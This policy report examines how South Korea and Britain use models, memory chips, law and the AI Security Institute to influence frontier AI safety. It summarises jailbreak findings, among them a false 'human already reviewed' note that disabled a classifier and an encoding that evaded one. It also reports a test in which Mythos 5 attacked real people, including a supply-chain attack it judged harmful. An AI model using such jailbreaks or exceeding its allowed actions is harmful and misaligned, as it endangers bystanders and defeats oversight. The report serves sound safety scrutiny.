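Artificial Analysis released a new version of its index in October, so Motif's score of 47 cannot be compared with the 26 that Mistral's Large 4 scored. Training compute gives a better idea of the distance to the frontier. SK Telecom trained A.X K1, its model for the first round, on about 10 trillion tokens, and the model uses 33 billion of its 519 billion parameters for each token. At six operations per active parameter per token, that comes to about 2 × 10^24 operations, or 2 per cent of California's frontier threshold. Its successor, A.X K2, has 688 billion parameters, according to *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지* (안 and 서, 2026). A.X K2 would have needed about fifty times as much compute as A.X K1 to reach the threshold.

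The government's support is modest by frontier standards. For the third round, it is lending the three remaining teams Nvidia chips that would cost about 120 billion won ($90 million) to rent for six months. Officials spoke of 1,000 chips but didn't make clear whether that was per team or in total. The rental cost works out to about $7 per chip per hour if each team gets 1,000 and $20 if they share 1,000, so 1,000 each is more likely. Mistral used almost four times that number for Large 4.

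By the autumn the ministry had concluded that the contest would not produce a frontier model. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, who ran LG AI Research before he joined the government, now says the project should bring Korean models closer to the open-weight models used worldwide. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos helped change officials' minds. The ministry still intends to choose two finalists in February 2027, but it has also proposed spending 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of public money on a separate frontier programme that would start in March.

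The 4.7 trillion won consists of 3.9 trillion won for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion won for training data, according to Nam (2026) in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*. Companies must match the state's investment. The money depends on the 2027 budget, which the National Assembly was due to vote on in December, according to 凤凰网's *韩国拟推4.7万亿韩元专项计划，明年3月起研发前沿AI大模型* (2026).

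Even if these chips were no faster than the Blackwells that Mistral used, 10,000 of them could perform 10^26 operations in four to eight months. South Korea could then have a model above California's compute threshold. But the programme's stated rivals are the leading Chinese open models, which are well behind the American ones.

### The AI Basic Act

South Korea also has a law, the AI Basic Act, that applies to foreign companies if their AI affects Korean users or the Korean market. It took effect on 22 January 2026. Its strictest safety duties, in Article 32, apply only to AI systems that took at least 10^26 operations to train, use state-of-the-art technology, and pose a risk of broad and serious harm to people's lives, physical safety or basic rights.

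A developer that meets all three conditions must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to accidents, and send the results to the ministry. The Act doesn't require the developer to let outsiders test the model or to get permission before releasing it.

The ministry was still drafting the detailed rules for Article 32 in August. Under the draft, a company would have to report a serious accident within 24 hours of learning of it, describe its first response within seven days of that report and explain the causes within fifteen. BSA (2026), a software industry group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, asked the ministry to postpone the rules until it had finished a wider review of the Act. It also objected that the draft did not say how serious an accident had to be before a company must report it, and pointed out that California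 normally allows fifteen days for the first report. The vagueness is a problem because companies might flood the ministry with reports of trivial errors. But if the 24-hour deadline stays in the final rules, South Korea would learn of some accidents two weeks before California does.

The penalties are small. According to the consultancy TIMEWELL, only three breaches carry fines, of up to 30 million won (about $22,000) each: failing to tell users that they are dealing with AI, failing to appoint a local agent and disobeying a corrective order. A developer that ignored its safety duties would therefore risk a fine only if it also disobeyed an order to correct the breach. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* says the ministry is generally postponing investigations and fines for at least a year, except after serious harm such as deaths.

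Large foreign companies with no office in South Korea, such as one with a million daily Korean users, must appoint an agent there to submit their safety reports. 이 (2026), in *국내대리인 역할은 무엇?*, points out that the law treats an agent's breaches as the company's own. The requirement matters less for OpenAI, one of the companies the safety duties were written for, because it already has an office in Seoul.

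No foreign developer is publicly known to have submitted a safety report under Article 32 or changed a practice because of it. In September 2025, the government said no model in the world had reached the compute threshold, The Asia Business Daily reported, although Epoch AI had already estimated that xAI's Grok 3 was above it. Any developer that meets California's threshold today also meets South Korea's, but whether it meets the other two conditions is open to dispute.

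In August, members of the National Assembly introduced a bill that could strengthen the law by letting the state designate and manage high-risk models. It was one of nine amendments proposed in about six weeks (안, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지*). For now, the AI Safety Institute has no legal right to see a model early, which is common outside the EU. Schwab and colleagues found that almost none of the testing bodies they examined had the power to act on their findings.

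The frontier programme would create a conflict of interest. The government plans to buy shares in the winning company, and the ministry that runs the competition also enforces the Act. If the programme succeeds, the first developer in South Korea above the threshold will be partly state-owned.

### Why AI chips need Korean memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of thin memory chips with thousands of tiny vertical connections running through it. Chip assemblers mount several stacks beside the processor, so data travels only a few millimetres.

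This matters because a processor has to read a model's parameters from memory every time it produces a token. Nvidia's B200 chip reads about 8 terabytes a second from its HBM, so it can read a model with 70 billion one-byte parameters about 114 times a second. The ordinary memory in a good server delivers roughly 0.6 terabytes a second, enough for about nine reads, so an expensive processor without HBM would spend most of its time waiting for data.

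Only three companies make HBM in large quantities. The market research firm Counterpoint estimated that SK hynix earned 57 per cent of worldwide HBM revenue in the third quarter of 2025, Samsung 22 per cent and Micron, an American company, 21 per cent. Together the two Korean companies had nearly four-fifths of the market, though their individual shares have probably changed since then because they compete fiercely.

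ASML's position in lithography is stronger in one way, because it has no competitor in extreme ultraviolet machines. Chatham House calls this a "geopolitical bargaining chip" for the Netherlands. But a chip factory can keep using its existing machines for years, whereas every new AI chip needs new memory, so an interruption in HBM supplies would hurt much sooner. SK hynix and Samsung also need ASML's machines to make their most advanced memory, so the Netherlands could cut off South Korea's supply of them.

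The American government has already used both chokepoints for its own purposes. Under American pressure, the Netherlands has never let ASML sell an extreme ultraviolet machine to China. In December 2024 Washington restricted sales of HBM to China, including HBM made in South Korea, on the grounds that Korean factories use American technology.

### If Seoul threatened to withhold memory

Suppose the South Korean government announced that it would block all exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) until OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to give its safety institute thirty days to test every new model before release. The White House discussed a similar period for its own testers in August 2026, so the demand would not be outlandish.

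If South Korea stopped exporting memory chips, ChatGPT and Claude would keep running, because the data centres behind them already have their memory. SK hynix and Samsung would lose sales immediately, which would hurt South Korea because chips made up about a quarter of its exports in 2025. Nvidia would be affected next, once it had used up its stocks. AI developers would be affected only when new chips failed to arrive, and those with the most computing power already installed would be affected least. South Korea's own frontier programme would also be waiting for its 10,000 Vera Rubin chips, which need HBM.

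Buyers could not replace the Korean companies quickly. Micron would have to make almost five times as much HBM, and a new memory factory takes at least two or three years to build. Even an experienced manufacturer can struggle to meet Nvidia's standards. Samsung announced a 12-layer version of its HBM in February 2024 but reportedly did not pass Nvidia's tests until September 2025. If the dispute were purely commercial, the developers ought to give in, because a month of testing would set them back far less than years without enough chips.

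Washington, however, would probably not let the developers decide. It could require a licence before any company gave an unreleased model to a foreign institute, much as it did for Mythos and Fable in June, which would leave them unable to meet Seoul's demand. It could also retaliate directly. Both Korean companies have large factories in China that need annual American approval for their equipment. In January 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told memory makers to build in America or pay a 100 per cent tariff. The United States also keeps about 28,500 troops in South Korea, and no government in Seoul would want to risk their withdrawal over a testing schedule.

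Samsung and SK hynix would also resist an embargo. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, warns that South Korea's AI ambitions may not suit the two companies' shareholders. An embargo would cost those shareholders a lot of money and give Micron the profits to expand. All of this would make the threat hard for the developers and Washington to believe.

South Korea has itself faced such a threat. In July 2019, during a dispute over compensation for wartime forced labour, Japan restricted exports of three chemicals that Korean chipmakers needed. The Korean companies found other suppliers, no major factory closed, and Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023. China's restrictions on rare earth exports were more effective in 2025, when they helped persuade the United States to suspend one of its own export-control rules for a year. But China could absorb American retaliation that South Korea could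 not, and it wanted relief from trade restrictions.

No state is publicly known to have used a hold on chips, memory or chipmaking machines to demand safer AI. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that such a hold is valuable in almost every future it considers, but mainly for keeping access to American models.

Seoul could apply quieter, more believable pressure by encouraging its companies to guarantee deliveries to developers that accept testing, without threatening anyone else. It had an opportunity in October 2025, when Sam Altman visited Seoul and OpenAI signed preliminary agreements with Samsung and SK for memory and data centres, but the announced terms did not mention safety testing. Such an offer would work best while memory is scarce, because a buyer with several willing suppliers would have little reason to accept conditions.

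### Models or memory?

The memory business has probably given South Korea much more influence with the United States than its models have. SK Telecom lost its place in Project Glasswing in June even though it led one of the contest's teams, while the two memory makers are not known to have lost theirs before the general cut-off. In October 2025 Nvidia, which needs their memory, promised South Korea more than 260,000 chips. Nvidia would find it hard to refuse a supplier as important as SK hynix, though the country's large market and its manufacturers' plans for AI also help explain the promise.

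South Korea got access in both cases, and its access to Mythos lasted less than two weeks. Neither asset is known to have changed how a frontier developer tests or releases its models. Companies made their safety promises at the 2024 Seoul summit before the model contest, without anyone having to threaten their memory supply.

South Korea may not even want to use its influence this way. *배경훈 부총리 “AI 속도조절 'No'”* (박, 2026) reports that Bae wrote in September that a country trying to catch up should not slow itself down just because the leaders might, though he also called for working brakes against the risks. SK hynix and Samsung also earn more when American companies build more data centres, so a safety rule that delayed large training runs would reduce some of South Korea's most valuable exports.

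## The United Kingdom: public money for British AI companies and computing

Britain is buying small stakes in start-ups, building public supercomputers and ordering chips from British designers. Unlike South Korea, it is not paying anyone to match the world's leading models. Google DeepMind, an American-owned frontier developer, is based in Britain, which might give the country more legal influence than any other middle power has.

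### Small stakes in British companies

The government launched the Sovereign AI Fund on 16 April 2026 with £500 million. Its first investment was in Callosum, a London start-up whose software lets different kinds of chips work together. By late November the fund had also bought stakes in at least six other companies. Ineffable Intelligence, founded by the former DeepMind researcher David Silver, is trying to build AI that learns from its own experience instead of human data. Isomorphic Labs designs drugs, CuspAI designs materials, OLIX and Fractile design chips, and Agon builds simulations for training military AI.

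In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £60 million for the fund. A month later, Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund backing British autonomous defence* (2026) put the increase at £140 million, which fits better with the "£600M+" on the fund's website. Some of this money is for research grants and government contracts, so not all of it is available for buying shares.

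The fund invests on market terms, usually £1 million to £10 million at a time, and according to EMEA Finance's *The UK government bets big on AI*, it doesn't disclose individual amounts. Investments of this size buy only a very small share of a successful company. The Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026) reports that Fractile's November round valued it at over £5 billion, so £10 million would have bought at most 0.2 per cent. The British Business Bank, also state-owned, invested in the same round, but that amount is not public either.

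The fund also gives start-ups free time on public supercomputers. In return, it has a right of first refusal on future investments in some of the first six recipients, according to the UK government's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*. That helps taxpayers share in any profits, but it gives the government no say over how a company tests its models. An independent committee, rather than ministers, makes the vast majority of investment decisions, according to *Sovereign AI Fund*, a written answer from the AI minister (Narayan, 2026). The conditions in Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* include due diligence and compliance with copyright law, but not safety testing.

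### The £1.1 billion plan

The government's other large programme is set out in its *UK AI Hardware Plan* (June 2026), which is mostly about chips. The plan's £1.1 billion includes private as well as public money. It is often called the AI sovereignty plan, for example in SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government's AI Sovereignty Plan*, published in September.

| Item | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
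| Supercomputer | £750m | A public machine combining several kinds of chip, with £400m of the money for specialised chips |
| Venture capital | up to £150m | The British Business Bank's contribution to a new hardware fund |
| Innovation | £120m | Prototypes and research, including at least £20m for a laboratory that tests new AI hardware |
| Skills | £80m | Student bursaries, doctoral training and work in schools |
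| Hardware security | £18m | Research on chips that resist hacking |

The supercomputer accounts for two-thirds of the money and is due in 2030, according to *UK commits £1.3bn to AI hardware, skills, and justice reform* (Stan, 2026). Playground Global, the American firm that manages the venture fund, is opening its first office abroad, in Britain, to run it.

The government has started ordering British AI chips, and on 6 December it announced contracts worth £146.8 million with Fractile, OLIX and Lumai, an Oxford company that computes with light (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million in further support*, 2026). The chips are designed to run finished models rather than train frontier ones. An early order helps a small company prove that its product works, but British designs would still depend on foreign manufacturers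 because the most advanced chip factories are all abroad.

The plan says that Britain should become "an indispensable partner" in parts of the supply chain, which Chatham House calls specialising. Britain already has one such company in Arm, which is based in Cambridge but mostly owned by Japan's SoftBank. Arm designs processors that many leading AI systems use alongside their main AI chips. In 2022 it reportedly decided not to offer its most powerful designs to China's Alibaba because it expected Britain and the United States to refuse export licences. Britain therefore has some legal control over an important technology, but there is no sign that it has used that control to ask an American developer for anything.

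### No frontier model

None of this money is meant to produce a model that competes with Claude or GPT. Sovereign AI's *From investment to sovereignty* (2026) proposes a "sovereign edge" in selected areas instead of a "sovereign wall" around everything, and rules out trying to outspend larger economies. The fund invests in new kinds of model, but it looks for methods that "don't require hyperscaler budgets", meaning those of the largest cloud companies. Sovereign AI also says on its website that Britain "does not need to build every model". Ministers have been less consistent. According to an MP's speech in Beyond the Vote's *Science, innovation and technology Committee*, the secretary of state told a committee that she wanted sovereign capability in frontier models as well as chips and compute.

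Lumen Sovereign, from the London start-up Cosine, is the closest thing to a British national model. *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that BT, HSBC and BAE have signed up to the project, and that Cosine will train this "UK frontier AI model" on Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol. Cosine is one of the six start-ups that received free computing time in April.

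Isambard has 5,448 Nvidia chips. Dawn, an older public machine in Cambridge, has 1,024 Intel chips, and Cambridge now has a newer machine called Zenith. A start-up can get up to one million chip-hours from the fund, about what all of Isambard provides in eight days. Each Isambard chip can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second. Under the assumptions used above for Mistral's Large 4, a million hours would give Cosine between 0.7 and 2.9 × 10^24 operations, at most 3 per cent of California's frontier threshold. Even with Isambard to itself, Cosine would need between nine months and three years to reach the threshold. The model it made with a million hours would not be a frontier model, but it could still be useful to banks and the armed forces, particularly if Cosine started from somebody else's open-weight model.

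The enlarged fund and the hardware plan total about £1.76 billion ($2.3 billion) over several years. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, reported about $91 billion of capital spending in 2025, mostly on servers and data centres. Not all of that was for AI, but at that rate Alphabet spends Britain's total in less than ten days. In September, British technology executives asked the government for £20 billion, equal to about three and a half months of Alphabet's capital spending (Woollacott, 2026, *UK tech execs call for £20 billion investment in sovereign AI*).

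The government can reasonably reply that it never entered that race. Chatham House considers fully homegrown AI economically and practically unrealistic for Britain. In another answer to Parliament, Narayan said that the fund aims to increase British "resilience, choice and influence". Backing several chip designers could bring resilience and choice if any of them succeeds, but he didn't explain whom Britain would influence or how.

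### DeepMind: British-based, American-owned

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, Britain lost the chance to have a domestically owned frontier developer. Google, which is based in California, now makes the important decisions about DeepMind's money, computing power and product releases. DeepMind's founders tried to keep some control. They made Google promise to set up an ethics board, whose members Google never named, and later spent years asking for more legal independence. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Google ended those talks in 2021 without granting it. The British government had no part in the ethics board agreement or the talks.

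People can easily exaggerate what Britain lost when Google bought DeepMind, because an independent DeepMind might not have stayed at the frontier. In 2019, DeepMind lost £477 million, more than Google had paid for it, and its parent wrote off £1.1 billion of its debts. No British investor was offering money on that scale. The whole Sovereign AI Fund, seven years later, would barely have covered DeepMind's 2019 loss.

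Ministers probably could not have stopped the sale under the law at the time. The National Security and Investment Act, in force since January 2022, gives them more power. It requires a buyer to notify the government before taking more than a quarter of a British AI company, and lets ministers block the deal or attach conditions. But the Act covers only deals completed since November 2020, so ministers cannot use it to undo Google's purchase. It also applies to the ownership of companies and gives ministers no general power over the release of models.

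British regulators have acted against Google and a DeepMind partner for reasons other than the severe risks of frontier models. In 2017 the Information Commissioner found that a London hospital trust had broken data protection law by giving DeepMind the records of 1.6 million patients. In October 2025 the competition authority gave Google's search business a special status that lets the authority impose rules on the company, including on AI-generated summaries in search results.

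A dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro showed how little Parliament could do about those risks. Google released the model in March 2025 but did not publish its model card until about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking the safety promises it had made in Seoul. Google said it was keeping them. The signatories could embarrass Google, which has its AI headquarters in London, but no British law required it to publish anything about the model's safety.

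Labour promised such a law in its 2024 election manifesto, with binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. By October 2026 ministers still had not agreed how far the rules should go, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026). In December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a legal requirement for independent testing, arguing that a law passed by Britain alone could restrict its access to technology developed overseas (*Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, Business Quarter, 2026).

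Reynolds's argument strengthens the bargaining case for a national model, because a country with a good enough one could legislate without fearing that foreign companies would stay away. His fear is reasonable after the June cut-off, which affected Britain even though it had passed no such law. But he may underestimate Britain's bargaining position with Google, which has thousands of staff in London and would find it awkward to withhold Gemini from the country where many of its makers live. A testing law would still have limits, because Google trains and runs its models in data centres around the world and could move sensitive work to California if British rules became too demanding. Britain has more legal power over a frontier developer than France or South Korea, but has never used it for frontier safety.

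### American data centres and free credits

The government backs British start-ups, but it has also signed agreements with American developers. Anthropic agreed in February 2025 to explore using Claude in public services, and later began work on an assistant for jobseekers on the government's website. OpenAI signed a similar, non-binding agreement that July, covering areas such as justice, education and possible investment in data centres. In December 2025 Google DeepMind promised British scientists priority access to some of its research tools and announced an automated materials laboratory in Britain.

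Companies promised the largest sums during President Trump's state visit in September 2025. Microsoft promised £22 billion over four years and Google £5 billion over two. Nvidia said that it and its partners would install up to 120,000 of its chips in Britain, over 20 times the number in Isambard. OpenAI also announced a British version of Stargate, but it has since pulled back from its foreign Stargate sites other than Abu Dhabi. That December, the United States suspended the technology agreement that accompanied the visit while it pressed Britain on other trade disputes, including the British tax on digital services.

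Critics say these deals make Britain more dependent. In July, a parliamentary committee warned that British scientists could lose access to key technologies "at a whim" (*UK scientists at risk of losing AI access 'at a whim'*, Times Higher Education, 2026). MPs have also called the American data company Palantir's role in public services an "unacceptable point of weakness" and urged the government to use a 2027 break clause in the company's NHS contract (*MPs Warn Palantir Role in Public Sector Is a Weak Point*, UKPOL). The government's own advisers, the Council for Science and Technology, warned in October that Britain could end up as a "high-value AI customer" (Daws, *Council for Science and Technology urges UK AI sovereignty plan*, 2026).

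The government is giving £100 million to a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats, and OpenAI and Anthropic are contributing up to £200 million in credits for using their models. HM Treasury announced this funding in a package that it said "cuts UK dependence on other countries", but the lab will probably build its methods around models that the US government can withdraw. The credits are still a good bargain for the lab, and it would be foolish to make scientists use a weaker British model to look for dangerous pathogens.

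Ministers answer that they are keeping their options open by working with several suppliers while building up British ones. This protects against commercial risks, such as one company raising its prices, but less well against the US government, which put limits on both Anthropic and OpenAI in June. Having the data centres in Britain wouldn't have helped either, because the order to Anthropic depended on the user's nationality, not the servers' location. Alwin Magimay of PA Consulting, quoted by SC Media UK, says that a business can get "operational sovereignty, but not strategic sovereignty" this way.

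The critics are therefore mostly right about models and public services. Their case is weaker on chips, because the government has at least begun to buy from British companies. It will take years to find out whether those companies can replace much of what Nvidia sells.

### What the money has changed

By the grades used here, Britain has obtained **access**: credits for its biosecurity laboratory, research tools for its scientists and commercial models for its civil servants. It probably owes little of this to the Sovereign AI Fund or Isambard, since American companies want the British government as a customer anyway. OpenAI also agreed to share more **information** about its models' abilities and risks with the AI Security Institute, but the two were working together before the fund existed.

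No frontier developer is known to have changed its testing, safeguards or releases because of Britain's investments, supercomputers or data-centre deals, and none of these gives Britain a veto. The government could have asked for more, for instance by making outside testing a condition of its contracts for public services, but no such condition is publicly known.

The public supercomputers may still contribute to AI safety, because the government's testers can also use them. Fractile's chief executive, Walter Goodwin, said the AI Security Institute would be among the bodies to benefit from his company's chips. More computing power would let the institute run longer and more demanding tests, provided developers keep giving it models to examine.

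## The United Kingdom: the AI Security Institute and access to unreleased models

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has done more to change how American developers safeguard their models than the country's supercomputers and stakes in start-ups. AISI is part of the science department and tests frontier models, often before their public release. Developers share these models voluntarily, and in September 2026 Anthropic stopped doing so for several weeks.

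### From taskforce to institute

The institute began in April 2023 as a government taskforce with £100 million. Its first chair, Ian Hogarth, had argued five years earlier in *AI Nationalism* that states would back national champions. He used the taskforce's money to hire people who could test other countries' models. Rishi Sunak's government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and the Labour government that followed renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025 to stress crime and national security.

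Sunak announced the new institute around the first global AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration there acknowledging that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. A smaller group of governments, which did not include China, agreed with the leading developers that states should help test models before and after release.

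The testing agreement was not binding, and for months it produced little. In April 2024 Politico reported that Google DeepMind was the only leading developer to have given the institute any early access. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, told Politico that testing before release was a nice idea but very hard to do. Two months later, Anthropic gave the institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its launch. By the end of 2024 the British institute and its American counterpart had published joint tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of OpenAI's o1.

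AISI now has more than 100 technical staff, including former senior staff from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its annual budget in 2025 was about £66 million, less than a tenth of what the government plans to spend on one supercomputer. That is still large for a safety institute, and Bloomberg calls AISI the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. AISI studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

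### What the testers get

When a model refuses to help with a pathogen, an ordinary customer can't tell whether it could have helped. The institute needs to find out, so developers often give it a version with the safeguards switched off, or one trained to answer everything. The institute tests what that version can do, then tries to break the safeguards on the version that customers will get.

Developers can also explain how their safeguards work. In 2025, for tests of its protections against biological misuse, OpenAI gave the institute unpublished details of how the protections were designed and let it turn some of them off individually. The testers could also read the written reasoning of the AI monitor that checks users' conversations. Real attackers would not have this access, but it helps testers find weaknesses sooner, which matters when they have only a few weeks before a launch.

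The institute tests models' cyber ability on simulated company networks. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete its 32-step network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. A month later it tested a newer version of the model. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that this version succeeded in six of ten attempts, and in three of ten on a second network that no model had beaten before. The British government thus had its own figures on a model that few people outside Anthropic could use.

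The institute sends its findings to the company, whose engineers decide what to fix, and may then test the repaired version. It doesn't certify models as safe and has no say in whether they are released. The attacks stay confidential. The public usually gets a paragraph or two in the system card, the report on testing that the company writes and publishes with a new model.

### What companies changed

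Three cases from the summer of 2025 have enough published detail to assess. All three concern jailbreaks. The most serious kind is a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to answer almost any forbidden question in a given field.

On 17 July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. OpenAI treated it as a model that might help a novice make a biological weapon. Before the launch, testers at the AI Security Institute found seven universal jailbreaks. In September, OpenAI wrote that the institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of flaws in ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, and that these had led it to make engineering fixes, change how it enforced its rules and further train the classifiers that screen conversations.

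The institute found several ways past the refusals of GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August. A separate monitor caught most of the resulting answers, but one jailbreak got past every layer of protection. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it was still patching this jailbreak, and that anyone developing such an attack would have set off many warnings and probably lost their account. The finding therefore led to a repair, but OpenAI launched the model before the repair was finished.

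Anthropic made a larger change after giving the British and American institutes early versions of the classifiers that protect Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 against requests about biological and similar weapons. The testers found that a false note saying a human had already reviewed the conversation could switch off detection entirely. They also built a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges in a code the classifiers did not recognise. Anthropic patched the first flaw and said it responded to the second by restructuring its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack.

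Anthropic's account comes closest to the definition of safety influence used here, because the company names the finding, the change and the connection between them. But Anthropic and OpenAI both published their accounts on 12 September 2025 to show how well they worked with governments, so neither had much reason to play down the findings. Both companies also have staff and outside testers who attack their models and might have found the same flaws a little later. Anthropic did not say whether the British or the American institute made each finding. The American institute was capable of making them, since it found two security flaws in ChatGPT agent that summer, which OpenAI fixed within one business day.

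According to the trends report, the institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, but finding them has become harder. Its experts needed ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one model, and more than seven hours in another released six months later. The institute's repeated attacks probably contributed to that increase, along with a good deal of work by the companies themselves.

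*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with identifying "dozens of vulnerabilities" before release, citing the science department's annual report for 2025 to 2026. The department runs the institute, so it is reporting on its own success. The number is still believable, since OpenAI alone acknowledged more than a dozen reports on two products in the first half of that financial year, but it isn't very informative. A jailbreak that defeats every layer of protection matters more than twenty that a monitor would catch, and no public list shows how many of the vulnerabilities were serious or how many the companies fixed.

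No developer has publicly attributed a delayed release to a British finding. On the four grades, the institute regularly gets information, has brought about change several times, and has no veto.

### The Seoul commitments

British diplomacy has had some effect too. Britain and South Korea hosted the second AI summit, in Seoul, in May 2024, and persuaded sixteen companies to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu, now called Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.2.

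Each company promised to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable and to explain how it would keep its models below them. It would not develop or release a model that it could not keep below these thresholds. It also promised to protect unreleased models from theft and to publish its framework before the Paris summit of February 2025.

By December 2025, ten of the original sixteen companies had kept their promise to publish a framework. METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks, but two of them, Nvidia and the start-up Magic, had joined the commitments after Seoul. The six original companies that had not published were Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute, IBM, Inflection AI, Samsung and Zhipu.

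Anthropic and OpenAI had both published frameworks in 2023, before the Seoul summit. The summit may have prompted Google, which published its first framework a few days beforehand. There is stronger evidence that it influenced Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, which published their first frameworks around the February deadline, and xAI, which published a draft then and finished it in August. Neither host had a frontier model, but companies wanted to attend their summit, and the hosts asked for something that the most careful companies were already doing.

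OpenAI and Anthropic have since loosened the frameworks they published. In April 2025 OpenAI allowed itself to relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, and it stopped tracking mass persuasion as a severe risk. Google, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its list that September. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training a model if it could not guarantee adequate protections in advance, arguing that stopping alone while others carried on would not make anyone safer. That argument may be right, but the most demanding commitment the companies signed in Seoul was to hold back a model they couldn't make safe, and each company can rewrite its pledge when it no longer wants to keep it.

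Part of the pledge is now law in California. Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it. Britain and South Korea can fairly claim to have made such frameworks normal before the law required them, but California's legislators had their own reasons for acting and were already debating AI safety before the Seoul summit.

### An accident in the institute's own tests

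The institute's relations with Anthropic became more complicated in the summer of 2026. Between 25 and 28 July, it tested seven models in a cyber exercise where each had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers gave the models internet access because a real attacker would have it. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the testers found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs.

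Nearly all of the unsanctioned actions came from one model, Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model, with its cyber safeguards off, took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. If both counts cover the same runs, the other six models together did so in one of 79.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people will install) against people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation to find out why. The model often reasoned, on bad grounds, that its targets were part of the exercise. But it also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real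 people. Models from other developers did similar things less often.

The incident was partly the institute's fault, because it had connected the models to the internet without watching them closely enough. It published a report within about a week and paused its riskiest cyber tests. By 1 October it had tightened internet access, begun monitoring tests as they run and reassessed how it designs them, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes these changes as the first phase of the work and reports that the institute could then resume most of its testing.

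The institute also made an unfavourable finding about Mythos 5 that Anthropic needed to know about, and both published their investigations on 23 October. Most developers have done less in response to bad news from an outsider. By that date, however, Anthropic had released the next version of the model without showing it to the institute first.

### Autumn 2026: access lost and regained

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September to approved partners in Project Glasswing. About a week later, the Financial Times reported that the company had not given the model to the institute beforehand, although comparable American organisations had received it. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* repeats the newspaper's claim that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. That can be true only since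 mid-2024, because companies shared so little before then. Anthropic gave no public explanation.

British officials feared that American companies were turning protectionist, but the government avoided criticising Anthropic. A spokesperson said of the risks that "no country can tackle them alone", and pointed out that the institute had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. At that point, Mythos 5.1 could still have been an exception.

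On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), Opus 5.5 was the second model Anthropic had withheld within a month.

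The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration's stated reason was to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. A senior official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". The institute had tested GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier, so either the Americans had tested it first or the policy was newer than the official suggested.

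The reason has some merit. A model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software is more dangerous the more people have it before those flaws are fixed. The July accident would also have given a cautious official an argument against sending unguarded models to London, although nobody in the administration is reported to have made that argument. But British hospitals and banks run much of the same software as American ones, and testing in both countries at once would have found more of the flaws sooner.

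Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, had advised Sunak on AI when the government set up the institute. According to Stan, he acknowledged that the institute had not had access to Anthropic's model. He had no legal power to demand it, so ministers took up the matter. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, privately lobbied the US administration, and on 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its position. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) carries Reuters's summary that developers could again show the institute unreleased models without coming into conflict with the administration.

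*UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) says the decision restored access to models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Politico had named only the first two, so it is unclear whether Google DeepMind ever stopped sharing its models. If it did, a company headquartered in London withheld its models from the British government at Washington's request.

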